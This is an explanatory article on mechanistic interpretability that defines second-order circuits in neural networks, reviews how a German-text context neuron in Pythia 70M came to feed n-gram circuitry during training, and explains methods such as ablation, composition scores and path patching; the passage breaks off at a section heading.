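# Second-order circuits: neural network circuits built from circuits that formed separately

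## What is a circuit, and what makes one second-order?

In an artificial neural network, a circuit is a subset of the components and connections that carries out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a car in a photograph. A second-order circuit is one whose parts were themselves working circuits before training connected them. The definition depends on how a circuit formed as well as on its structure, so the same wiring can be second-order in one network and not in another. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to describe a circuit that handles German text in a small language model. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

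### Components, features and links

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function; the result is the neuron's activation. The weights are random at first, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a score called the loss measures how wrong they were, and the training procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is two bits if that probability was one in four, and zero if it was one. Gradient descent follows only the immediate slope of the loss, so it doesn't push the weights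 towards a change that would lower the loss only after some other change had happened.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in the text, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Two kinds of component use it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) contain the neurons and work on each position separately. After three layers the vector at one position is

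h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, each a is what the attention heads of a layer added, and each m is what the MLP layer added. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it.

The sum also lets us define a link between two components fairly exactly. Suppose an early neuron adds a vector in direction u whenever it is active, and a later neuron has input weights v. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the early neuron contributes its activation times the dot product v·u to the later neuron's input. If v·u is zero, the early neuron does not affect the later one. Training can create a link by turning v towards u, without changing the early neuron. The two neurons need not be in neighbouring layers, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, because every later layer has access to the same stream.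 So, late in training, a component can start using a signal that has served another purpose until then. Two components are in composition when one uses the other's output as its input and their joint behaviour depends on it.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either as the activity of a neuron or as a direction in its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a candidate feature only if its activity predicts the property and changing that activity changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Single neurons often don't match single features. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and features that use the nearly perpendicular directions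 interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can have several unrelated meanings without it.

Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Their standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The definition sets no minimum size, so a circuit can be part of a larger one, and is then called a constituent circuit.

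To find out what depends on a component, researchers ablate it by replacing its activity with a constant, then measure what gets worse. In mean ablation, the constant is the component's average over a reference set of texts. Quirke and colleagues held a German-detecting neuron at its average value on English text. Unlike setting the neuron to zero, this preserves any constant level that other components rely on. But substituting the average isn't always harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, a value the network never produces by itself.

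Ablation works on any saved copy of a network, including a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training. Researchers can trace how a circuit formed only if someone has kept enough checkpoints. Much of the evidence about circuit formation comes from the Pythia models, a public family of small language models, because they were released with many checkpoints. Companies rarely release theirs, as the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra remarks in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

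### A car detector made of wheels and windows

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by inspecting the weights between its neurons. It found a neuron in a middle-to-late layer that detects cars. The neuron draws on features from earlier layers and responds to windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and to wheels in the lower part. For each position in a car neuron's patch, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) generated a picture of what the weights there collectively respond to. The pictures showed window features above wheel features.

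Every neuron in InceptionV1 computes from the layer before it, so a wheel detector is itself the output of a smaller circuit. Olah and colleagues describe the same nesting in more detail earlier in the network, where a curve detector draws on simpler curve detectors. Those that match its orientation at each point along the curve excite it, and those with the opposing orientation inhibit it. The car detector also feeds the next layer, where the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is a case of superposition, and it causes little trouble as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

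This structure doesn't show whether the wheel and window detectors formed before the car detector. Olah and colleagues studied a finished network, and its weights don't record the order in which its features formed. Perhaps the car neuron first relied on some cruder cue, and the wheel detectors sharpened later because a car neuron was already there to use them.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give some reason to take that alternative seriously. They trained a different image network, AlexNet, to recognise places, and at successive points in training they matched the units of its last convolutional layer to concepts that people had labelled in a set of images. Detectors for whole objects and for object parts both began to emerge at about 10,000 training iterations. Two units detected road first, and one ended up detecting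 cars and the other airplanes. These results weaken the assumption that parts have to come first, but they don't settle what happened in InceptionV1, because all these units belong to a single layer, where part detectors cannot feed object detectors.

The final wiring can also hide an earlier version of the same circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b during training. Early on, information about whether a subject is singular or plural travels mainly through an attention head in layer 15. By the end, it travels mainly through one in layer 13, and the connections of the neurons around the two heads have changed to match. Someone with only the last checkpoint would have little reason to suspect that the older route existed. The title of The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* is a mocking name for the practice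 of studying a model's final state while ignoring how it developed.

### The three conditions

Quirke and colleagues describe a circuit made of "pre-existing components" that formed "with independent functions" and fitted together only afterwards. Spelled out, that gives three conditions:

1. Each part existed before the link.
2. Each part then did useful work without the other.
3. The joint behaviour now depends on the link.

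A part exists only if its neurons already perform the computation they will later contribute to the larger circuit. The presence of the neurons isn't enough, because all of them are there from the start of training, with random weights.

A part of a network can exist without being useful. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of neurons in an image classifier that fire strongly for only one class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks perform better when researchers prevent them from developing. The test for useful work is therefore whether removing the part, at a checkpoint before the link forms, makes the model worse at something. "Without the other" means without the other constituent circuit, not without the rest of the network, because almost nothing inside a network has any effect without the layers that turn activations into an output.

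The dependence requirement excludes circuits that only work in parallel. For example, two circuits can each add a vector to the residual stream that raises the probability of the same token. The prediction is better with both than with either alone, but neither circuit takes the other's output as input, so there is no link between them to cut and they don't form a second-order circuit.

The three conditions don't specify how quickly the parts must join. At one point Quirke and colleagues define second-order circuits as forming gradually, rather than in a phase transition, which is a rapid change in what a network can do over a short stretch of training. They observed gradual formation in one circuit, but requiring it would exclude a circuit made from two older ones that joined abruptly. It seems better to measure how quickly the parts join, and whether the loss falls when they do, than to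 make either part of the definition.

### One finished circuit, three histories

An invented example shows what the conditions rule out. A small language model trains on short texts, each of which names four people, the object each one owns and the city where each one lives. The pairings are randomized for every text. Some texts end with a two-step question, such as "In which city does the owner of the key live?" In the trained model, an owner circuit identifies the key's owner and adds that person's name to the residual stream. A home circuit then uses the name to find the city. Guessing at random among the four cities would give a loss of two bits per answer, but the trained model is always right and has zero loss. Ablating either circuit, or cutting the link between them, raises the loss back to two bits.

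At least three kinds of training could have produced it.

Suppose the texts had also contained one-step questions from the beginning, such as "Who owns the key?" and "Where does Ann live?" The owner circuit lowers the loss on owner questions, and the home circuit lowers it on home questions, where it takes the name from the question. For a while both circuits work, but the model still answers only one in four two-step questions correctly. Then the home circuit also starts to take names from the owner circuit's output. The combined circuit is second-order because its parts formed separately and were joined later.

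Without the one-step questions, neither circuit would be useful alone. An owner circuit would add "Ann" to the residual stream, but nothing there could turn the name into a city, and a home circuit would have no name to look up. Neither would save any of the two bits by itself, so barring a lucky accident, they would form together or not at all. This history fails the condition that the parts did useful work before they were linked. It normally also fails the condition that they existed before the link, because gradient descent doesn't favor building and keeping one half without the other.

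In the remaining history, the texts contain owner questions but no home questions. The owner circuit forms early and is useful immediately. The home circuit forms later, and from the start it takes as input the name that the owner circuit provides. The owner circuit satisfies both historical conditions, but the home circuit satisfies neither, because it did not exist before the link and never did anything without the owner circuit.

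| History | Owner questions, midway | Home questions, midway | Two-step questions, midway | Two-step questions, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts joined later | Always right | Always right | One in four | Always right |
| Parts formed together | Never asked | Never asked | One in four | Always right |
| New part on an old one | Always right | Never asked | One in four | Always right |

All three satisfy the dependence condition, and ablation at the end of training gives the same result for each. The condition could also fail in a model where both circuits work. If every text mentioned the key's city right beside the key, the model could copy the city from there, and neither circuit would affect the answer.

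Parity gives an exact mathematical example of the case in which neither part is useful alone. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained small transformers on this task, in which the network receives a row of random bits and must output whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. If the answer depends on five positions, knowing four of the bits still leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, because the fifth can flip the answer. Dong proves that no feature built on an incomplete subset of the positions can bring the loss below chance, and that the gradient, averaged over the data, does not move such features, so only random variation between batches does.

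Parity is an extreme case, chosen because it allows no partial credit. Dong expects real circuits to assemble in stages wherever a part has some use of its own. In related experiments with artificial tasks, the time a circuit took to form followed the number of missing parts far more closely than the size of the finished circuit. A five-part circuit with two parts already built took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to form as a three-part circuit with none built.

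Real language models may also grow new parts onto older ones. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features through the training of two Pythia models. In the smaller model, it compares features that were present after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Of the quarter active in the most varied contexts, 43 percent survived, compared with 0.6 percent of the quarter active in the least varied. Features that appeared later became attached to these survivors. However, the attachments are based mostly on shared contexts, and a later feature can be active in the same contexts as an older one without using its output.

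Testing whether each part of a finished circuit is still useful alone doesn't reliably show whether the parts formed separately. In the invented example, a model that answers "where does Ann live?" evidently has a home circuit that works without the owner circuit. But it may have gained that ability after the link formed, if home questions entered the texts late. A part can also lose its original job once it has a new one, and then a test at the end of training finds no independent use although there once was one.

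## What did the German-text circuit in Pythia show?

Quirke and colleagues used checkpoints saved during training to study how a circuit formed in Pythia 70M, one of the smallest Pythia language models, with 70 million parameters. Tests on the final model alone can't recover that history. In the trained model, a neuron that detects German text feeds later layers that complete common German phrases, and the completions get much worse without it. Early in training, the model could already detect German and complete the phrases, but the completions did not yet depend on the neuron. That dependence grew slowly over the rest of training.

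The combined circuit is a contextual n-gram, which predicts the last token of an n-gram (a run of n tokens) only in one kind of text, in this case German. For a trigram (a run of three), it predicts the third token after the first two.

### Neurons that respond to a language

The German neuron is a context neuron, meaning that it is active throughout one kind of text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already found such neurons in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including neurons for French, US patent documents and the programming language Go. They expected a model to reserve whole neurons for context because knowing that a passage is in French, for example, helps to predict almost every token in it, so interference from other features would worsen many predictions. Context neurons can also help a model tell apart tokens that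 look the same. For example, many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the billion-parameter model responds to it only in Go code.

The neurons don't match human categories perfectly. The French neuron also responds to French names in text in other languages, and many code neurons are inactive inside comments. Gurnee and Nanda later supervised the German study, so the two papers share some methods as well as their subject.

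A single context neuron matters much more in the smaller model than in the larger one. When Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so it is much easier to see what a context neuron does in the small one.

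N-grams, by contrast, are far too numerous for each to have its own neuron, and the same study found that early layers represent them in superposition. Several neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Only the sum of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. The German circuit therefore combines a single identifiable neuron with a more diffuse representation of n-grams. Quirke and colleagues attribute the n-grams to neurons in late layers, but note that individual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons.

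### Finding the German neuron

To find neurons that detect German, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal activity. Each probe's only input was the activation of one neuron. The text came from German and English proceedings of the European Parliament, which are part of Pythia's training data. For each neuron, the researchers collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English, used 16,000 of them to fit the probe's threshold, and tested it on the remaining 4,000.

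The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of values labelled German that really came from German text, with recall R, the share of German values that the probe labelled German:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect probe has an F1 of 1. The two languages were equally common, so a probe that labels everything German would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives a baseline F1 of 0.67.

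The best neuron was L3N669, neuron 669 in layer 3. The model has six layers, numbered from zero, so two later layers can use its output.

A high F1 only shows that the neuron's activity carries the information. Ablating the neuron tests whether the model uses that information. Holding the neuron at its average activation on English text raised the trained model's loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

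### Separating direct and indirect effects

That increase could happen in two ways. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The residual stream still includes the neuron's output, so the neuron can raise the logits of German tokens by itself, which is its direct effect. The neuron can also change the logits by altering the outputs of later attention heads and MLP layers, which is its indirect effect. Only the indirect effect is evidence of composition.

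The separation works by running the model on the same text several times and controlling the two routes independently. Let a be the neuron's real activation and ā its average on English text. L(x, y) is the loss when the neuron itself contributes x and the later layers produce the output they would if its activation were y.

1. Run the model normally, which gives L(a, a), and save the activations of all later layers.
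2. Run it again with the neuron fixed at ā, but force the later layers to repeat their saved activations. The loss is L(ā, a), and its rise over the normal run is the direct effect.
3. Fix the neuron at ā and let the later layers respond. The loss is L(ā, ā), and its rise is the total effect. Save the later layers' activations again.
4. Restore the neuron to a, but force the later layers to repeat the activations from step 3. The loss is L(a, ā), and its rise is the indirect effect.

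The two effects don't have to add up to the total, because loss is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose the odds on the right token are 16 to 1, and each route multiplies the odds by four. The loss is then 0.09 bits. Removing one route lowers the odds to 4 to 1 and raises the loss to 0.32 bits, while removing both makes the odds even and raises the loss to 1 bit. Removing either route alone therefore adds 0.23 bits, but removing both adds 0.91. A small indirect effect can therefore mean that the direct route compensated when the indirect route was removed.

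The indirect effect also measures the combined influence of everything after the neuron, so it shows that something in the later layers used the neuron's output, but not which components did.

### The 189 trigrams

On German text in general, the direct and indirect effects of ablating the neuron both contributed substantially to the increase in loss. To find out what the later layers were doing, Quirke and colleagues looked for trigrams with a large indirect effect. They kept those where ablating the neuron raised the loss a lot, the loss was low with the neuron intact, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

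The researchers then checked that these really were trigrams, since the third token might be predictable for some other reason, such as the topic of the speech. They put each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones. If the model still predicts the third token after this meaningless string, the first two tokens and a German-looking context must be enough. In the 189 cases analysed, the damage from ablation came from the indirect effect.

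### The order of events

Around checkpoint 10, the model's loss fell rapidly on English text, German text and nearly all the trigrams. L3N669 became a German detector during the same phase transition. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30.

The model came to rely on the neuron later. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20, but by more than 10 percent at checkpoint 100. Ablation had a negligible effect on the loss for the trigrams before checkpoint 30. After that, the increase in loss grew gradually until it exceeded 100 percent.

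A loss increase of over 100 percent may mean only a modest drop in probability. Doubling the loss on a token squares its probability, so a model that gave the right token a probability of 90 percent would now give it 81 percent. Low initial loss was one of the requirements for including a trigram, and a low starting point makes large percentage increases easier to get.

Checkpoint numbers also measure time unevenly. The model card, *pythia 70m*, lists 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The paper doesn't give training steps for its checkpoint numbers, so they show the order of events better than the time between them.

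### What the parts did before they were linked

A second-order circuit needs parts that were already useful, and there is fairly good evidence that the n-gram part was. Between the phase transition and checkpoint 30, the model predicted the trigrams nearly as well as it ever would, and fixing the German neuron at its average activation on English text hardly affected these predictions. So whatever completed the trigrams then did not depend on this neuron.

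Early in training, the neuron's own effect was to make common German tokens more likely. Quirke and colleagues measured this by taking the dot product of the neuron's output weights with each token's vector in the unembedding matrix, which gives the amount by which a unit of activation directly raises that token's logit. The calculation uses only the weights, not any text. They started with the 200 most frequent tokens in each language and removed those without letters and those common to both, which left 188 per language. The neuron strongly boosted the German tokens, while its average boost to the English ones stayed close to zero throughout training. Boosting common German tokens is a crude but sensible response to detecting German, since words like *und* and *der* are likely almost anywhere in a German text, and it doesn't require any n-gram circuit.

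It is less clear how much the German neuron, L3N669, helped at the time. The 0.4 percent increase from ablating it at checkpoint 20 covers both routes together, so the direct boost can't have helped much on average. Ablating one neuron understates its usefulness if others carry the same information, but that probably doesn't explain the small effect here. Many other neurons detected German around checkpoint 10, and most of them had stopped by checkpoint 15. The paper says it is unclear why context neurons form so early when the model makes so little use of them. So the German neuron probably meets the requirement of earlier useful work, but only narrowly.

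### Two hundred detectors that the model barely used

At some point in training, 229 neurons, roughly one in fifty of the model's neurons, detected German text with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most became accurate around checkpoint 10 and lost their accuracy between checkpoints 10 and 15, but L3N669 kept improving.

For most of these neurons, ablating the neuron alone had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. The measurements covered only every tenth checkpoint, so if a neuron detected German only briefly, few of them were taken while it did. Even so, it is odd for a network to develop so many accurate detectors and not use them.

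Quirke and colleagues compare the early neurons to the single-class neurons in image classifiers, which also form early and later disappear. The resemblance is only partial, because ablating the image neurons does have an effect for a while. Alternatively, the early neurons may not have been detecting German as such. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out*, when discussing earlier work, that language models learn how frequent each token is overall before they learn how tokens depend on what came before. A neuron that responded to a few dozen common German tokens might separate the two languages rather well without representing the language of the passage. Nobody seems to have checked whether the early neurons worked this way.

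Short-lived features also occur outside German text and beyond the smallest Pythia models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B and found that low-level and uninterpretable features faded over training, while detectors for more abstract grammatical categories appeared and grew stronger.

### A link that didn't improve the predictions

After the phase transition, the model's loss on the trigrams improved only marginally, even though its predictions on them came to depend heavily on the German neuron. This is puzzling because gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, yet the connection it built seems not to have helped these predictions.

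The dependence could grow without changing the predictions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a late neuron's activation equals its total input when that is positive and is zero otherwise. The first two tokens of a trigram contribute 3 and a constant bias contributes −2, so the activation is 1. During training, the German neuron comes to contribute 4 on German text, while the bias falls to −6. The total on German text is still 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, so the model predicts the third token as before. But if the German neuron is held at its English level, say zero, the total is 3 − 6 = −3 and the late neuron is inactive.

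In this example, the link changes normal operation only on text that isn't German, where the late neuron is no longer active when its two tokens appear. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the real circuit has a similar benefit, by reducing interference between features in superposition.

It was also unexpected that the link grew gradually. Earlier work, particularly the quantization model of neural scaling, had suggested that networks acquire their abilities in discrete units, each in its own phase transition. This probably explains why the paper's discussion section includes gradual formation in the definition of a second-order circuit, while the definition in its results section requires only that the components already existed.

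The term "second-order circuit" was not settled either. In their abstract for ATTRIB, a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, Quirke and colleagues called the German circuit a "hierarchical feature". That phrase would also fit the car detector in InceptionV1, whose parts may or may not have formed first, whereas "second-order circuit" suggests a sequence. They also described the context neuron's own circuit in the abstract as forming gradually, but wrote in the full paper that the model mostly learned the neuron during the phase transition. The F1 score rose quickly to 0.9 and then slowly to 0.97, which could support either description.

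### Does the selection of trigrams explain the result?

Quirke and colleagues chose the 189 trigrams because the trained model depends on L3N669 to predict them, so the trigrams are not a representative sample of German. Their dependence on the neuron at the end of training follows from this selection, and the size of the effect is little evidence about other n-grams. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about n-grams in general. They are also unsure whether the neuron contributes to other circuits.

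But the selection doesn't explain the earlier part of the timeline. The filter didn't require the model to predict the trigrams already at checkpoint 20, or to do so without the German neuron. The predictions and the dependence on the neuron could have appeared together, but the predictions came first. If anything, the selection makes the flat loss more striking. Choosing trigrams for their low loss in the trained model favors those that happened to do well at the end, which should make the loss appear to fall late in training.

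A more serious gap is that the experiments track how well the model predicts the trigrams over time, but not which late-layer neurons make the predictions. The circuits that worked at checkpoint 20 may have slowly faded while new ones that relied on the German neuron from the start replaced them. The total loss could stay flat during such a replacement, and the dependence on the neuron would rise gradually, as it did. The result would then be a new part built on an old one, rather than two old parts that training joined. This is plausible because the subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1b moved its main route from one attention head to another during training. Tracking the input weights of the relevant late neurons across checkpoints would help to distinguish a replacement from a new connection between old parts.

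### Warm-up and the timing of the parts

Quirke and colleagues point out that the phase transition around checkpoint 10 coincides with the learning rate warm-up, so it may be an idiosyncrasy of the optimizer. During this warm-up, at the start of Pythia's training, the learning rate (which scales the size of each weight change) rises steadily from a low value.

An experiment by He and colleagues offers indirect evidence on this. They found that the unembedding matrix, which they call the readout, reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600 in three larger Pythia models. The warm-up ends within that window, at step 1,430. To test whether the warm-up sets the timing, they trained models with 31 million parameters on Pythia's data and halved the warm-up to 715 steps in one of them. The readout's typical feature peaked at the same checkpoint as with the full warm-up. Changing the readout's own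 learning rate did move the peak, which came at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate.

This result makes it slightly less likely that the warm-up controls everything that happens early in training. But it is weak evidence about the German neuron, because the experiment did not examine context neurons and had only one run per condition, with fairly widely spaced checkpoints.

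The same work raises another problem with dating the circuits. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe on the final hidden state distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The hidden state contained the information before the readout could use it. The trigram loss depends on the readout, but the F1 score of the German neuron does not, so some of the n-gram circuitry could be older than its loss curve suggests. The two parts might not have formed as simultaneously as they seem to have.

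The learning-rate warm-up doesn't matter very much for the claim about second-order circuits. The parts need to form before the link between them, but they can form at the same time or at different times, even if the learning rate is the cause. The dependence grew mostly after checkpoint 30, when the model could already detect German and complete the trigrams. The warm-up is a bigger problem for treating checkpoint 10 as a natural phase transition.

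### Other neurons and other models

These findings come from one neuron in one small model. Other language models probably also learn n-grams early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models overfit to longer and longer n-grams as training proceeds. But no one appears to have published a replication of the second-order result for another context neuron in Pythia 70M or for any other model.

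Context neurons have also been found in other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons that are always active on text that isn't English. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words like "colour", "whilst" and "Scotland" push its input in one direction, and words like "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other. Gibson identified hundreds of context-sensitive neurons from the model's weights and a single sample text, without recording activations over a large corpus. A similar method could reduce the computation needed to look for candidates at many checkpoints, but both studies examined only fully trained models.

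*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) followed a multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, through its training to see whether separate representations of the same concept in different languages, such as "house", "casa" and "Haus", merge into a shared one. Such a merger changes what neurons represent, but it doesn't require one working circuit to start using another's output.

Repeating the German experiment in a much larger model might be difficult. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a single language neuron accounts for only 0.2 percent of the loss, so ablating one neuron at a time could miss a link that runs through a group of them. A fair replication would have to find and ablate the group at each checkpoint.

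## How can one tell that one circuit feeds another?

One circuit feeds another if changing only the signal that passes between them changes what the later circuit does. In a trained network, the weights show which components could be linked. To learn whether the model uses a link on a given kind of text, researchers have to intervene on the model as it runs. Quirke and colleagues measured the indirect effect with such an intervention, but other methods also identify the component that receives the signal.

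### Queries, keys and values

A neuron has one set of input weights, so one dot product measures its link to an earlier neuron. An attention head has three sets, which it uses to compute a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream.

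Elhage and colleagues combine these steps into two matrices per head. If the current position has stream vector x and an earlier position has vector y, the attention score between them is xᵀW_QK y, so W_QK determines where the head attends. When the head attends to the earlier position, it adds W_OV y to the stream. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one by changing x (query composition), the y in the attention score (key composition), or the y multiplied by W_OV (value composition).

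Query and key composition change where the later head attends. The induction circuit relies on key composition. A previous-token head stores at each position the token that came before it, and the induction head attends to positions where that stored token matches the current one. Value composition changes what the later head moves, and two heads linked this way behave much like one. If the earlier head copies from the previous token and the later one copies from the subject of the sentence, the pair copies from the token before the subject.

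### What the weights can show

Elhage and colleagues score each kind of composition between an earlier head h₁ and a later head h₂:

Query: ‖W_QK(h₂)ᵀ W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK(h₂)ᵀ‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖)

Key: ‖W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖)

Value: ‖W_OV(h₂) W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_OV(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score is zero if the later head's input weights give zero for every direction in which the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed one.

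Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. The earlier head copies the second coordinate of one position into the first coordinate of another, and the later head's key depends on both coordinates, with weights 3 and 4. With semicolons between the rows, the key composition is:

W_OV(h₁) = [0 1; 0 0], with norm 1

W_QK(h₂) = [3 4; 0 0], with norm 5

W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁) = [0 3; 0 0], with norm 3

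The score is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6, slightly below the average of about 0.64 for random matrices of this kind in two dimensions. The typical random score falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In Pythia 70M, whose stream has 512 dimensions, it would be about 0.04, and a score of 0.6 would be far above that. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

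"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported one clear link between heads in a two-layer model with no MLP layers, which was key composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads. A later correction fixed a bug in the code behind the diagram of composition scores. The corrected diagram still shows this link, but it also shows that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

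A high score means that a link is possible, not that the model uses it. The calculation involves no text, so the earlier head might add almost nothing on the texts where the later one matters. It might also add the same vector at every position, which would change all the keys' scores equally. Since attention depends only on the differences between scores, the later head's attention would stay the same. A component between the two might also cancel the signal.

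A low score doesn't rule out a link either. The signal could pass through an MLP layer, which the formulas leave out. The norm also combines all directions, so a single important direction can have little effect on the score. This may be common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the signals that make heads attend where they do and found that most used only one direction of the receiving head's W_QK.

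### Replacing the signal on one edge

Path patching tests whether the model uses a particular link. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary, and the model gives it a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of such prompts. For each prompt, the researchers made a counterfactual version with three unrelated names, which has the same grammar but no right answer.

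Suppose the question is whether a sender head feeds the query of a receiver head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the general procedure as four runs of the model, which in this case are:

1. Run the counterfactual sentence and save the sender's output.
2. Run the original sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original again with the sender's output from run 1, holding all other heads at their values from run 2. Save the query that the receiver now computes.
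4. Run the original once more, replacing only the receiver's query with the one from run 3. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the model's answer.

The measure here is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If this difference drops, the model was using that edge. In Wang and colleagues' version, MLP layers recompute during run 3, so an edge between two heads can include a path through an MLP layer.

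Replacing a component's whole output is a cruder test, because it amounts to patching every edge that leaves the component (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* evaluated circuits both with only the edges that the search had selected and with every edge that leaves a selected component. The extra edges raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim that one circuit feeds another is about particular edges, so a test of whole components can't establish it.

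Patching can also show what an edge carries. In the invented example of the key, suppose Ann owns the key in one text and Ben owns it in an otherwise identical text. If the home circuit uses the owner circuit's output, patching that output from Ben's text into Ann's along this edge alone should make the model answer with Ben's city. This is much more specific than predicting that the model will do worse.

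Wang and colleagues traced a circuit backwards from the model's answer and found all three kinds of composition in it. Name mover heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Their queries depend on a group of heads that steer them away from the repeated name. The values of that group come partly from induction heads, whose keys depend on previous-token heads. The researchers then tested what the induction heads and some similar heads were passing on. Changing the position of the repeated name in these heads' output did at least 88 percent as much damage as patching the group that receives it. Changing which name it was, at the same position, did less than 8 percent as much. So the link mostly carries the name's position, although induction heads are best known for copying tokens.

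Patching an edge changes nothing if the original and counterfactual sentences both contain the information that the edge carries. Wang and colleagues kept the grammar the same in both sentences, so their experiment could not detect a link that carries only grammatical information.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A researcher hypothesizes which paths matter, then gives the model the original input along those paths and a counterfactual input along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simplest account of induction, in which a previous-token head feeds the keys of the induction heads and the current token feeds their queries directly. In a two-layer model, this account explained only 28.2 percent of the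 induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths in which the same tokens pass through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 percent, so even the standard example of composition has more inputs than its usual description includes.

### Backup components

Ablation can miss a link that the model normally uses. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, compensated for the loss. The researchers suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

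Researchers can look for backups by removing the known components and repeating the search, which is how Wang and colleagues found theirs. They also removed various sets of heads from both their circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. With some sets, the results differed by up to 87 percent of the model's original preference for the right name, so the circuit is incomplete.

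Backups could also affect the German result. Ablating L3N669 alone at checkpoint 20 can't rule out that other German detectors were giving the n-gram circuits the same information. Few of them were still accurate by then, but ablating all the remaining ones together would be a better test.

### Searching thousands of edges

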